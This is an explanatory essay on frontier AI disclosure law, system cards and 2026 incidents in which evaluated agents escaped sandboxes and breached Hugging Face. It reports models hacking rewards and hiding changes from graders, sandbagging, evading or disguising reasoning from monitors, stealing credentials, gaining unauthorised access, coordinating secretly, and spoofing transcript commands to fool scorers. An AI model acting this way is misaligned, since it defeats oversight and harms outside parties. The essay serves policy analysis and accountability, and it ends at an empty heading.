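# Disclosure law for frontier AI training and observed model behaviour, and the reliance on whistleblowers

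## How frontier models are trained, and who sees what happens

Disclosure law for frontier AI sets out what developers must tell the public or a government about how they train their frontier models and how those models behave. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and its developer is the company that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The rules are recent. California's, the first of their kind in the United States, took effect on January 1, 2026. Where no rule requires disclosure, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish and on whistleblowers, meaning current or former insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to a superior, an authority or the public.

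Any disclosure rule has to apply at some stage of a model's development or use, and developers learn different things at different stages. They learn much of it before release, when almost nobody else is examining the model.

### From pretraining to release

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens (fragments of text about as long as a short word) through the model. After each batch, software slightly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting the parameters, using data or rewards.

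At this point the developer mostly learns quantities, such as how many chips are running and for how long, how much text has gone in, and how far the prediction error has fallen. It also saves copies of the half-trained model, called snapshots, and can test them for sudden gains in ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, the company generally tests several snapshots during training and bases its final judgement partly on the trend among them. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model on its testing, risks and safeguards.)

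Outsiders see very little of this. The owner of a rented data centre could tell how many chips are busy, but not what the model has learned. The public gets a rough description. Anthropic, for example, lists the kinds of source it used, such as public web pages, private datasets and text that other models generated. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest band on the form.

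Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour or skills, usually on much smaller and more carefully chosen material. This stage turns a model that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. The developer learns how reliably the assistant refuses, and can compare it with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards, which gives a better idea of what the model could do if misused. Contract workers see parts of this stage, since Anthropic engages people through data-work platforms to choose between answers and to attack the model with hostile prompts.

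In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Suppose the task is to repair a program, and the score is the number of automatic checks the program passes. The model can score well by fixing the fault or by tampering with the checks, and training reinforces whichever it did. Engineers call this tampering "reward hacking".

At this stage, a developer can also watch the model act over long stretches. In many tasks, the model works as an agent, meaning it takes actions with tools over many steps, such as running code or using websites, and each attempt leaves a transcript. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), so the transcript can also include the model's working.

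Training produces far too many transcripts for people to read. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used software to screen 15% of the reinforcement-learning transcripts, and condensed more than a million training transcripts into summaries of summaries. Anthropic found what it calls a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, or gave a different answer from the one it had reached in its reasoning. These cases could only be found with access to the transcripts, which stay in the company.

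Evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, run alongside training, and some outsiders take part. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Opus 5 for hacking skill and for alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developer intends). But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, and the published results mostly describe the final snapshot with its safeguards on, though the alignment chapter also covers some earlier snapshots.

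Developers can also miss some of what their models do. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, known as sandbagging, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. They still limit what any reporting duty can reveal, because a company cannot report behaviour it failed to notice.

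A developer's own staff use a model inside the company before its release, and sometimes instead of releasing it. The developer may then see the model take unauthorised actions during everyday work. Anthropic's monitoring caught Claude Opus 5 trying to get round safety filters and network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. An early snapshot guessed passwords after an accidental logout. Anthropic estimates that such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses by the model), or fewer than 100 per million, and judges that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. Employees and outside pilot users had access to the model at this point, but everyone else had to wait for the system card to learn about this behaviour.

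OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use them, and it monitors all of their tool use through a system that pages a human who can stop the work. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. The models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an internal evaluation, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

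Once a model is released, customers, academics, journalists and rivals can test it, but they get only the finished version behind its safeguards. The developer keeps the snapshots, the helpful-only version and the transcripts. A model can also do harm without being released. One of those involved in the Hugging Face break-in was a pre-release model that OpenAI described as more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol.

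### Estimating training compute

Laws usually define which models they cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. California sets its threshold at more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer can work out a model's training compute in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data, whereas capability is much harder to predict.

For a standard language model, the European Commission (2025) gives this approximation in its guidelines for AI companies:

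C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains the 6. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which is two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more.

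A hypothetical model has 1 trillion parameters (10^12) and is trained on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13). Pretraining takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 10% below California's threshold of 10^26. If the developer then uses 1.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold.

The invented model is over the legal threshold only if the law adds the training stages together. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads it the same way. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Under the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, a fine-tuned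 model was covered if it started from a model that the bill already covered and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. If the bill is read as keeping the stages separate, it would not have covered the invented model, because 9 × 10^25 is below the main threshold and 1.5 × 10^25 is below the one for fine-tuning.

Counting reinforcement learning as well as pretraining towards a law's compute threshold matters because reinforcement learning is where a model practises long tasks and tool use, and where it may learn to cheat. If only pretraining counted, a developer would have a reason to stop it just under the threshold and do the rest of the training afterwards.

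The total also depends on which operations are counted. The European Commission includes those used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, all 100 count. The Commission excludes testing, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are then used to train another model (distillation). Much of a distilled model's skill can therefore come from operations that are not included in its total.

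This calculation is harder for outsiders because developers often keep P and D secret. Some models also use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count. If the hypothetical model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, pretraining would take 9 × 10^24 operations, and an estimate based on its total parameter count would be ten times too high.

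The other method estimates computation from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached. A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, would perform 9 × 10^25 operations in about 105 days at 40% of peak. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. Even a well-informed outsider, who knew the number of chips and the days they ran but not the share, could therefore arrive at anything from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, a range that includes California's line. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 rests on second-hand reporting, and Epoch AI grades it as possibly wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. The Commission asks developers themselves for accuracy within 30%, but the invented model clears the line by only 5%.

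### Facts about a run and observations of behaviour

The facts about a training run include its compute, its start date, the number of chips, the number of parameters, and the amount and sources of the data. The developer can reconstruct these from its records even if nobody examined them at the time, and an inspector could check many of them against logs and invoices.

Observations of behaviour are different because they depend on monitoring and interpretation. Anthropic found the password-guessing through monitoring, and it took judgement to decide that the model was only trying to finish its task. The categories used to describe behaviour can also change. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and six days later it renamed and revised the section on what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. It also removed a comparison chart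 to reduce confusion.

A law that requires companies to report training runs can ask for as little as a run's size and start date. Knowing that a very large run has begun tells a regulator where to look, perhaps months before there is any behaviour to report, but not whether the model deceives people. A duty to report behaviour addresses what people actually worry about, but drafters have to define what counts as alarming and how hard the company must look for it.

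Companies can disclose much more about how a model behaves than about how it was trained. OpenAI devotes long chapters of the Astra card to jailbreaks, alignment and monitoring, but the section on data and training is three paragraphs long and gives no figures for compute, parameters or tokens. A reader therefore can't calculate from the card alone whether Astra crosses a legal threshold.

### Three routes out of the company

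Information of either kind leaves a developer through publication, through a confidential report to an authority, or through an insider who discloses it.

Anyone can read what a company publishes, but the company chooses the contents within whatever limits the law sets. Some of what companies publish is candid. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* disclosed that the company had paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and had held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer. Anthropic has tried checking its own selection. It gave another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal message channels and asked whether a draft of the alignment chapter matched them. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but flagged two main shortfalls, one of which was that the draft understated internal measurements of Claude Opus 5 making confident claims and later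 retracting them. Anthropic then revised the text. The assurance is weak because the checker was Anthropic's own product and had instructions to respect competitive secrets, but an outsider without access to the internal record could not have made the comparison.

A company can report confidentially to officials, who can ask questions, and can include details it would not publish. These reports may be voluntary or required by law. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026, a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The statute exempts those summaries from the state's public-records act, so the public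 cannot obtain them through a records request.

Whistleblowing is valuable because an insider can speak without the company's approval. But a single employee sees only part of the work, may have signed a contract promising silence, and could lose their job for speaking.

Occasionally outsiders find out in another way. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. This kind of discovery depends on the model's actions reaching computers outside the developer's own.

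No US law generally requires developers to report alarming behaviour they find in training or testing. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer from mid-September, found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Most existing duties apply at release or after serious harm. California requires developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model and to report certain grave incidents to the state, including one narrow class of deception by a model against its developer. The European Union requires notice earlier, within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*.

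## What developers publish by choice

Most of what outsiders know about a frontier model's behaviour before release comes from documents its developer wrote. The main one is the system card, which covers a single model or a pair of closely related ones. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the danger from its models as a group. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 links to a redacted version of the August 2026 risk report. These documents are not wholly voluntary, because California now requires some kind of report when a developer releases a frontier model. But a company could probably meet that requirement in far fewer pages, and it includes much of the detail about how models behave by choice.

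### What the documents contain

The training section of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives no figure for training compute, and the training entries for the newest Claude models on Anthropic's Transparency Hub do not give one either. The Hub is a web page where Anthropic (2026) summarises its cards.

OpenAI describes Astra's training data only as "diverse datasets" that it filtered, partly to reduce personal information. In its card for GPT-5.5, five months earlier, OpenAI mentioned material it obtains through partnerships with third parties and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It also described classifiers that help keep sexual content involving minors out of the training data. None of this is in the training section of the Astra card, although Astra is more capable than GPT-5.5 and, by OpenAI's own assessment, more dangerous.

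Anthropic describes the data for Claude Opus 5.5 in one sentence, which lists the kinds of sources, including user data. For the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 5, it gave rough quantities in a training data summary. It selected a size range for text and ticked the box for more than 1 billion images, but did not name the private datasets. The summary appears to follow the European Union's template, so a regulator probably asked for the most exact figures Anthropic gives about its data.

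Both companies describe the aims of their fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but leave out the quantities. OpenAI teaches Astra its Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, through a large set of worked examples. It also says that it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, but does not say how much reinforcement learning it did. Anthropic refers to "substantial post-training" meant to bring Claude's behaviour into line with a document of values it calls Claude's constitution.

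Developers give more attention to behaviour during training. OpenAI tracked how often Astra reasoned about its own grading or monitoring, and found that this rose slightly during training, by an amount that varied between datasets. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, went further. It reported that the model considered how its work would be judged, even in early training scenarios that gave no clear sign of grading. Anthropic also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and in a small share of reinforcement-learning episodes found similar reasoning that never appeared in the text.

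*Reward Hacking*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic used summarising tools to review several hundred thousand training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, for reward hacking. In one case, which came from the model's evaluations rather than the training transcripts, the model kept re-running the same code in the hope of a lucky measurement, and its notes included "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low".

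OpenAI also reports how a model might behave in internal use before that use begins. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, cut off each conversation before the final turn, and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, complete it. Another model simulated the computer's responses, and a monitor graded the results. Astra received 34 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 for serious misbehaviour, meaning something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged case, a user asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI also reported that Astra searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

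Outside testers contribute some of the least flattering results. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a fully simulated environment. In 60 of 499 attempts, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted into open-source software. The instructions in those attempts did not mention internet access. When the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went after outside targets in 2 of 500 attempts.

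Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought on two of those days. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, though, about half of all samples contained a remark that Astra was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, and OpenAI published that conclusion in its own card.

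| Item | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 and the 5.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Absent from the training section | Absent from the summaries' training entries |
| Data sources | Absent beyond "diverse datasets" | Partly stated: kinds of source, with broad size bands for Opus 5 |
| Fine-tuning | Partly stated: aims and some methods | Partly stated: aims |
| Reinforcement learning | Partly stated: purpose, and some of what OpenAI penalises | Partly stated: some account of how Anthropic screened transcripts |
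| Behaviour seen in training | Partly stated: trends in reasoning about grading and in control of reasoning | Partly stated: examples of reward hacking and concealment |
| Internal use | Stated: controls, monitoring and a simulation on staff tasks | Stated for Opus 5: kinds of unauthorised action and an estimated rate |
| Outside testing | Stated: UK AI Security Institute and Apollo, with limits | Stated for Opus 5: UK AI Security Institute |

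A card's length can be a misleading guide to how much it discloses. A card can run to 150 pages, as the one for Claude Opus 4.5 did, without disclosing the model's size.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI's disclosures about Astra include how well the model can control what it writes in its chain of thought, which monitors read for signs of bad intent. To measure this, OpenAI gives a model a problem together with an arbitrary rule about its reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters, and counts how often the model obeys. A model that rarely follows such rules probably can't disguise its reasoning from a monitor either.

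Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. In one example, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk, as instructed, and still answered an unrelated history question correctly. OpenAI found that this ability grew especially during reinforcement learning. It had not seen this in earlier models and does not know why it happened.

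It is hard to think of a current law that would have required OpenAI to publish this finding. Nobody was hurt, the model didn't break into anything, and the finding is a trend in a laboratory measurement. It is still bad news for OpenAI, which relies on monitoring as a second line of defence and wrote that a few more such declines would make it much less confident in that monitoring. OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions in the first place.

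OpenAI also promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it doesn't put a number on the limit. Outsiders will be able to compare the next model's scores with Astra's, but they won't be able to tell whether OpenAI has kept the promise.

Anthropic's equivalent disclosure for Claude Opus 5.5 is easy to miss because it appears alongside a reassuring test result. During some training exercises, Claude hid code changes from the automated grader so that its work would pass. Anthropic gave records of those sessions to several models and asked for summaries, without mentioning the hidden changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model than Opus 5.5, disclosed the changes 96.2% of the time, and Opus 5.5 did so about as often.

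Anthropic volunteered that one of its models had deceived a grader in training, the kind of observation that usually stays inside a company. Its summary doesn't identify the model, give the number of sessions, or explain whether the hiding worked. The last omission matters most, because training would have discouraged concealment if the grader caught the changes and rewarded it if the grader passed the work. Even if the model usually confesses when someone later asks it for a summary, that doesn't settle which of these happened.

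Anthropic's summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, includes another figure about Opus 5.5 for comparison. The test measures whether a model can carry out a secret harmful task alongside its assigned job without a monitor noticing. With its reasoning hidden from the monitor, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one version, and Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time. Together with OpenAI's results, this suggests that the two companies' most important disclosures are about whether monitors can trust the chain of thought.

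### Mistakes that companies have admitted

Developers generally try not to score a model on its chain of thought. If they did, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well without changing its behaviour, and developers could no longer rely on that reasoning to warn them of problems. In documents published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had accidentally given the scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were already on sale.

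Customers had been using two models for some weeks before anyone outside Anthropic learned of a fault in their training, which the company chose to disclose. The released models showed no obvious sign of the error, and outside testers would have had to guess at it.

OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that no significant direct pressure of this kind acted on Astra's chain of thought. This is probably an honest statement of what its engineers know, but it does not rule out small or indirect pressure, and outsiders cannot check it against the training code.

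Other admissions concern reporting rather than training. In the change log of its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged misreporting which data from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it had used in training. The error mattered because training on similar puzzles tends to raise a model's score. Anthropic later added a paragraph to the card to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark almost three weeks after release because it had misconfigured the test.

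These logs are a modest but useful safeguard because they show readers that a claim has changed and when. An error appears in them only if someone at the company notices it and the company is willing to publish it, and there is no way to count the errors that went unnoticed or unpublished.

### Late, short and missing reports

Developers sometimes publish the report weeks after releasing the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card (Google's name for a short system card) about three weeks later. In the meantime, Google said it considered the release experimental, but members of the public were already using the model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card for it only in August, after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised the omission.

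OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one. *Canonical Provider Documentation*, a list of model documents from the software vendor Ask Sage, still marks the two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano, as having "no formal card". OpenAI's explanation is reasonable if the models were behind the frontier, but the company decides which models count as frontier models, and it does so before anyone else can test them.

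A report can also come out on time and contain little. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasted the 150 pages of Anthropic's card for that model with Google's brief card for Gemini 3 Pro, in which the company withheld test results. He also complained that Anthropic in several places described a test without reporting the result. Five months later, his *GPT 5.5* called OpenAI's card "stingy" compared with the two Anthropic cards he had just read.

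The differences between companies' cards are too large to be explained by reviewers' tastes, and two organisations have tried to measure them. A longer card is not necessarily better, although reviewers who enjoy reading long cards will tend to prefer them.

### The two indices

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led team of academic researchers, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Each covers whether the company discloses a particular fact about how it built the model, what the model is like, or how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, the average across 13 companies was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before.

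IBM came first with 95. The frontier developers scored much lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35, Meta at 31 (down from 60 in 2024) and xAI at 14. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators between the two editions and assessed some secretive companies for the first time, so the fall in the average overstates how much behaviour changed. Scores were lowest for training data, training compute, and the use and impact of models after release. The cards for Astra and Opus 5.5 also leave out information about training data and compute, which suggests that withholding it is a settled habit of the industry.

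The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades companies on safety practices as well as disclosure, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts used 35 indicators in six areas. They gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had improved slightly since the summer edition. Marks were lowest for what the institute calls existential safety, which mostly means having a credible plan for controlling systems more capable than people. No company got better than a D in that area.

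OpenAI does poorly in one of the two exercises and shares the top grade in the other. It publishes a lot about how it tests its models and very little about how it makes them, so its grade depends on which of these the exercise covers.

Neither score can show that a published statement is true. A company that published a false figure for its training compute would earn the same point as one that published the right figure, at least until somebody caught it. Readers also can't tell whether a disclosure is complete, since a company that describes ten alarming episodes from training may have seen fifty.

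Even an honest and complete report is only as accurate as the tools used to measure the model's behaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes a test of the classifier that flags misbehaviour. As thezvi reads the results, the classifier detected 20 of 21 clearly serious incidents, but only 69% of a wider set of 63 borderline ones. Any misbehaviour rate based on such a classifier will tend to be too low, and most of the missed cases will be subtle.

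*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the verdicts in Anthropic's card are more confident than the methods allow. The evaluators come largely from the same family of models as the one under test, so when they judge it to be well behaved, they may just share its blind spots. The critique also argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises that it is being tested. It describes the card as unusually thorough and honest about its limits, and it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

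### Why companies publish, and why they hold back

Companies need a reason to publish unflattering results, since critics can quote them. The main reason is probably reputation. Business customers and governments want evidence that a product is safe, and reviewers compare each new card with its rivals' within days. A detailed card also lets a company make its own case. In its chapters on Astra's alignment, OpenAI reports plenty of bad news but also argues for releasing the model, comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly every page.

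Research norms also encourage disclosure. Many of the people who write these documents trained as scientists, and they describe methods and limitations as they would in a paper. They also have friends at other laboratories. Some of the criticism of xAI over Grok 4 came from employees of its competitors, and once one company reports how often its model detects that it is being tested, the next company's researchers will find it awkward to omit the figure. Staff may also press for publication because they are worried about what they have seen.

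The tone of these disclosures depends on the audience. In its launch material for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic described an airline-booking test in which the airline's policy forbade changes to the cheapest tickets. The model found an "insightful (and legitimate)" way round this by upgrading the ticket first. dave-engineer (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5 system card*, found the same behaviour on page 25 of the system card, where Anthropic described the model as exploiting loopholes, apparently out of empathy for customers in difficulty. The launch material presented the behaviour as clever, without the card's suggestion that empathy can lead the model to work around rules.

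Companies rarely explain why they leave something out, so readers have to infer the reasons from what they publish and what they omit. Competition best fits the evidence. The cards omit the amount of compute, the mixture of data and the design of reinforcement-learning tasks, all of which would help a rival build a similar model. A list of behavioural faults would help a rival much less. Naming datasets could also invite lawsuits from copyright holders.

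Developers have safety reasons for withholding some details. A full account of how a model breaks into computers would help people who want to do the same, and details of tests on biological weapons would help people who want to build them. Publishing the exact questions in an evaluation can spoil it, because the text may end up in the training data of later models. These are good reasons for withholding particular passages, but not for withholding the number of operations in a training run, which would not help an attacker.

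Developers that disclose more also expose themselves to more criticism. Critics could question Anthropic's verdicts on Opus 4.8 in detail because Anthropic had described its methods in detail, and OpenAI's problem with Astra's chain of thought became a public issue only because OpenAI measured it and published the result. A company that publishes a six-page report can be criticised only for its brevity, and that complaint is usually forgotten by the time the next model appears.

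## How the incidents of 2026 became known

A system card covers what a company noticed and decided to write up. In 2026 outsiders had another source of information, because models in testing or training reached computers belonging to other people, and some of those people noticed. For each case, one can ask when it happened and when the developer, the affected party and the public found out.

The dates for the Australian case are provisional. (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.)

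| Incident | Event | Developer learned | Affected party learned | Public learned | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 13 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Victim |
| DSEwiki, a German website | From May | Some weeks before September 4, according to insiders | June, when a moderator began deleting pages | September 4 | Outside researchers |
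| Wikimedia | Some of it probably in May | Unconfirmed | By October 5 | October 5 | Victim |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August, according to OpenAI | September 10 | By mid-October | Unconfirmed |
| Three organisations reached by Anthropic's models | From April | By July 30 | Unconfirmed | July 30 | Developer |

The table's entry for Anthropic is based on the company's own disclosure of July 30, which the news agency Anadolu reported. Anthropic's models had breached the three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The table is a selection and leaves out the incidents reported at Meta and Google. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies by late July, according to The Decoder.

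### The Hugging Face case

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. The first signs of trouble inside OpenAI came two months before the July break-in.

OpenAI's own technical report, published on August 26, gives the fullest chronology. On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to bypass the block on internet access and failed. A few days later, agents in another run began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal server, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access.

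Staff at OpenAI had seen the behaviour about six weeks before the break-in. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. The responders traced it to a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym and noticed that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. The server failed on July 4 under the volume of agent activity. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. The company told the software's vendor about the flaw on July 6 and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

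By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The June responders had known about the board for more than a week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Anyone drafting a reporting duty would face the question of when a company "knows" something, because the responders knew part of it in June but the people who might have had to file a report did not.

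Agents got out to the internet again on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13, when Hugging Face cut them off. Hugging Face published a notice about the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI identified its own agents partly by exchanging information with Hugging Face, the company they had attacked. On July 19 OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its internal systems, which according to the company had played no part in the attack. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.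 Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picked out this exchange as his favourite detail.

OpenAI (2026) published a statement on July 21, only a day after making the connection. It credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, which is accurate for the July 19 alert, but did not mention the signs in May and June. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. It also clarified that the "pre-release model" in its first statement was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

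Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that dated corrections like these are not evidence that public reporting failed, but that silently changing the claims would be a failure. That seems right. The earlier message boards became public on August 5, when OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference, and the detailed chronology followed three weeks later. Fortune (2026) counted 37 pages in OpenAI's report and 91 in a separate report that outside investigators published the same day.

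### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of their investigation in detail, and these matter almost as much as the findings.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments, and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they complained of gaps. OpenAI also chose the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. That left out the events in May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

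Both sides agreed on seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. Everything else was out of scope, including:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective
- how far the security breach extended
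- how well OpenAI had investigated it, and whether its planned fixes would work
- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern
- how training had produced it.

These are most of the questions a regulator would start with. METR itself had proposed the last two in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents.

Within those limits, the investigators had substantial access. They read, or had software read, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, which the investigators valued at roughly $400,000. The investigators could not question the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, and they had no direct access to the company's infrastructure.

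OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. The investigators wrote that, apart from cases they flagged in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and said this had affected some judgement calls during drafting. They still stand by their conclusions. Their candid admission shows the weakness of an inquiry that depends on a company's invitation.

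A report like this can establish a good deal about conduct. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators tested how complete their data was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity that week.

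The investigators also changed the accepted explanation. In July, OpenAI had said the models were trying to steal the answers to a test, but the investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. More than 7% of the transcripts contained traces of this, all from small experiments. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the scorer.

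The investigators relied on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed nothing to contradict it. There was so much text that they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was responsible for about 5% of the activity under investigation. They describe these AI assistants as often unreliable. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so the two documents do not confirm each other, even though they came out together. Readers can put considerable weight on the account of what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. But the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the absence of criticism is not evidence of how good the safeguards were.

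### Incidents that others found

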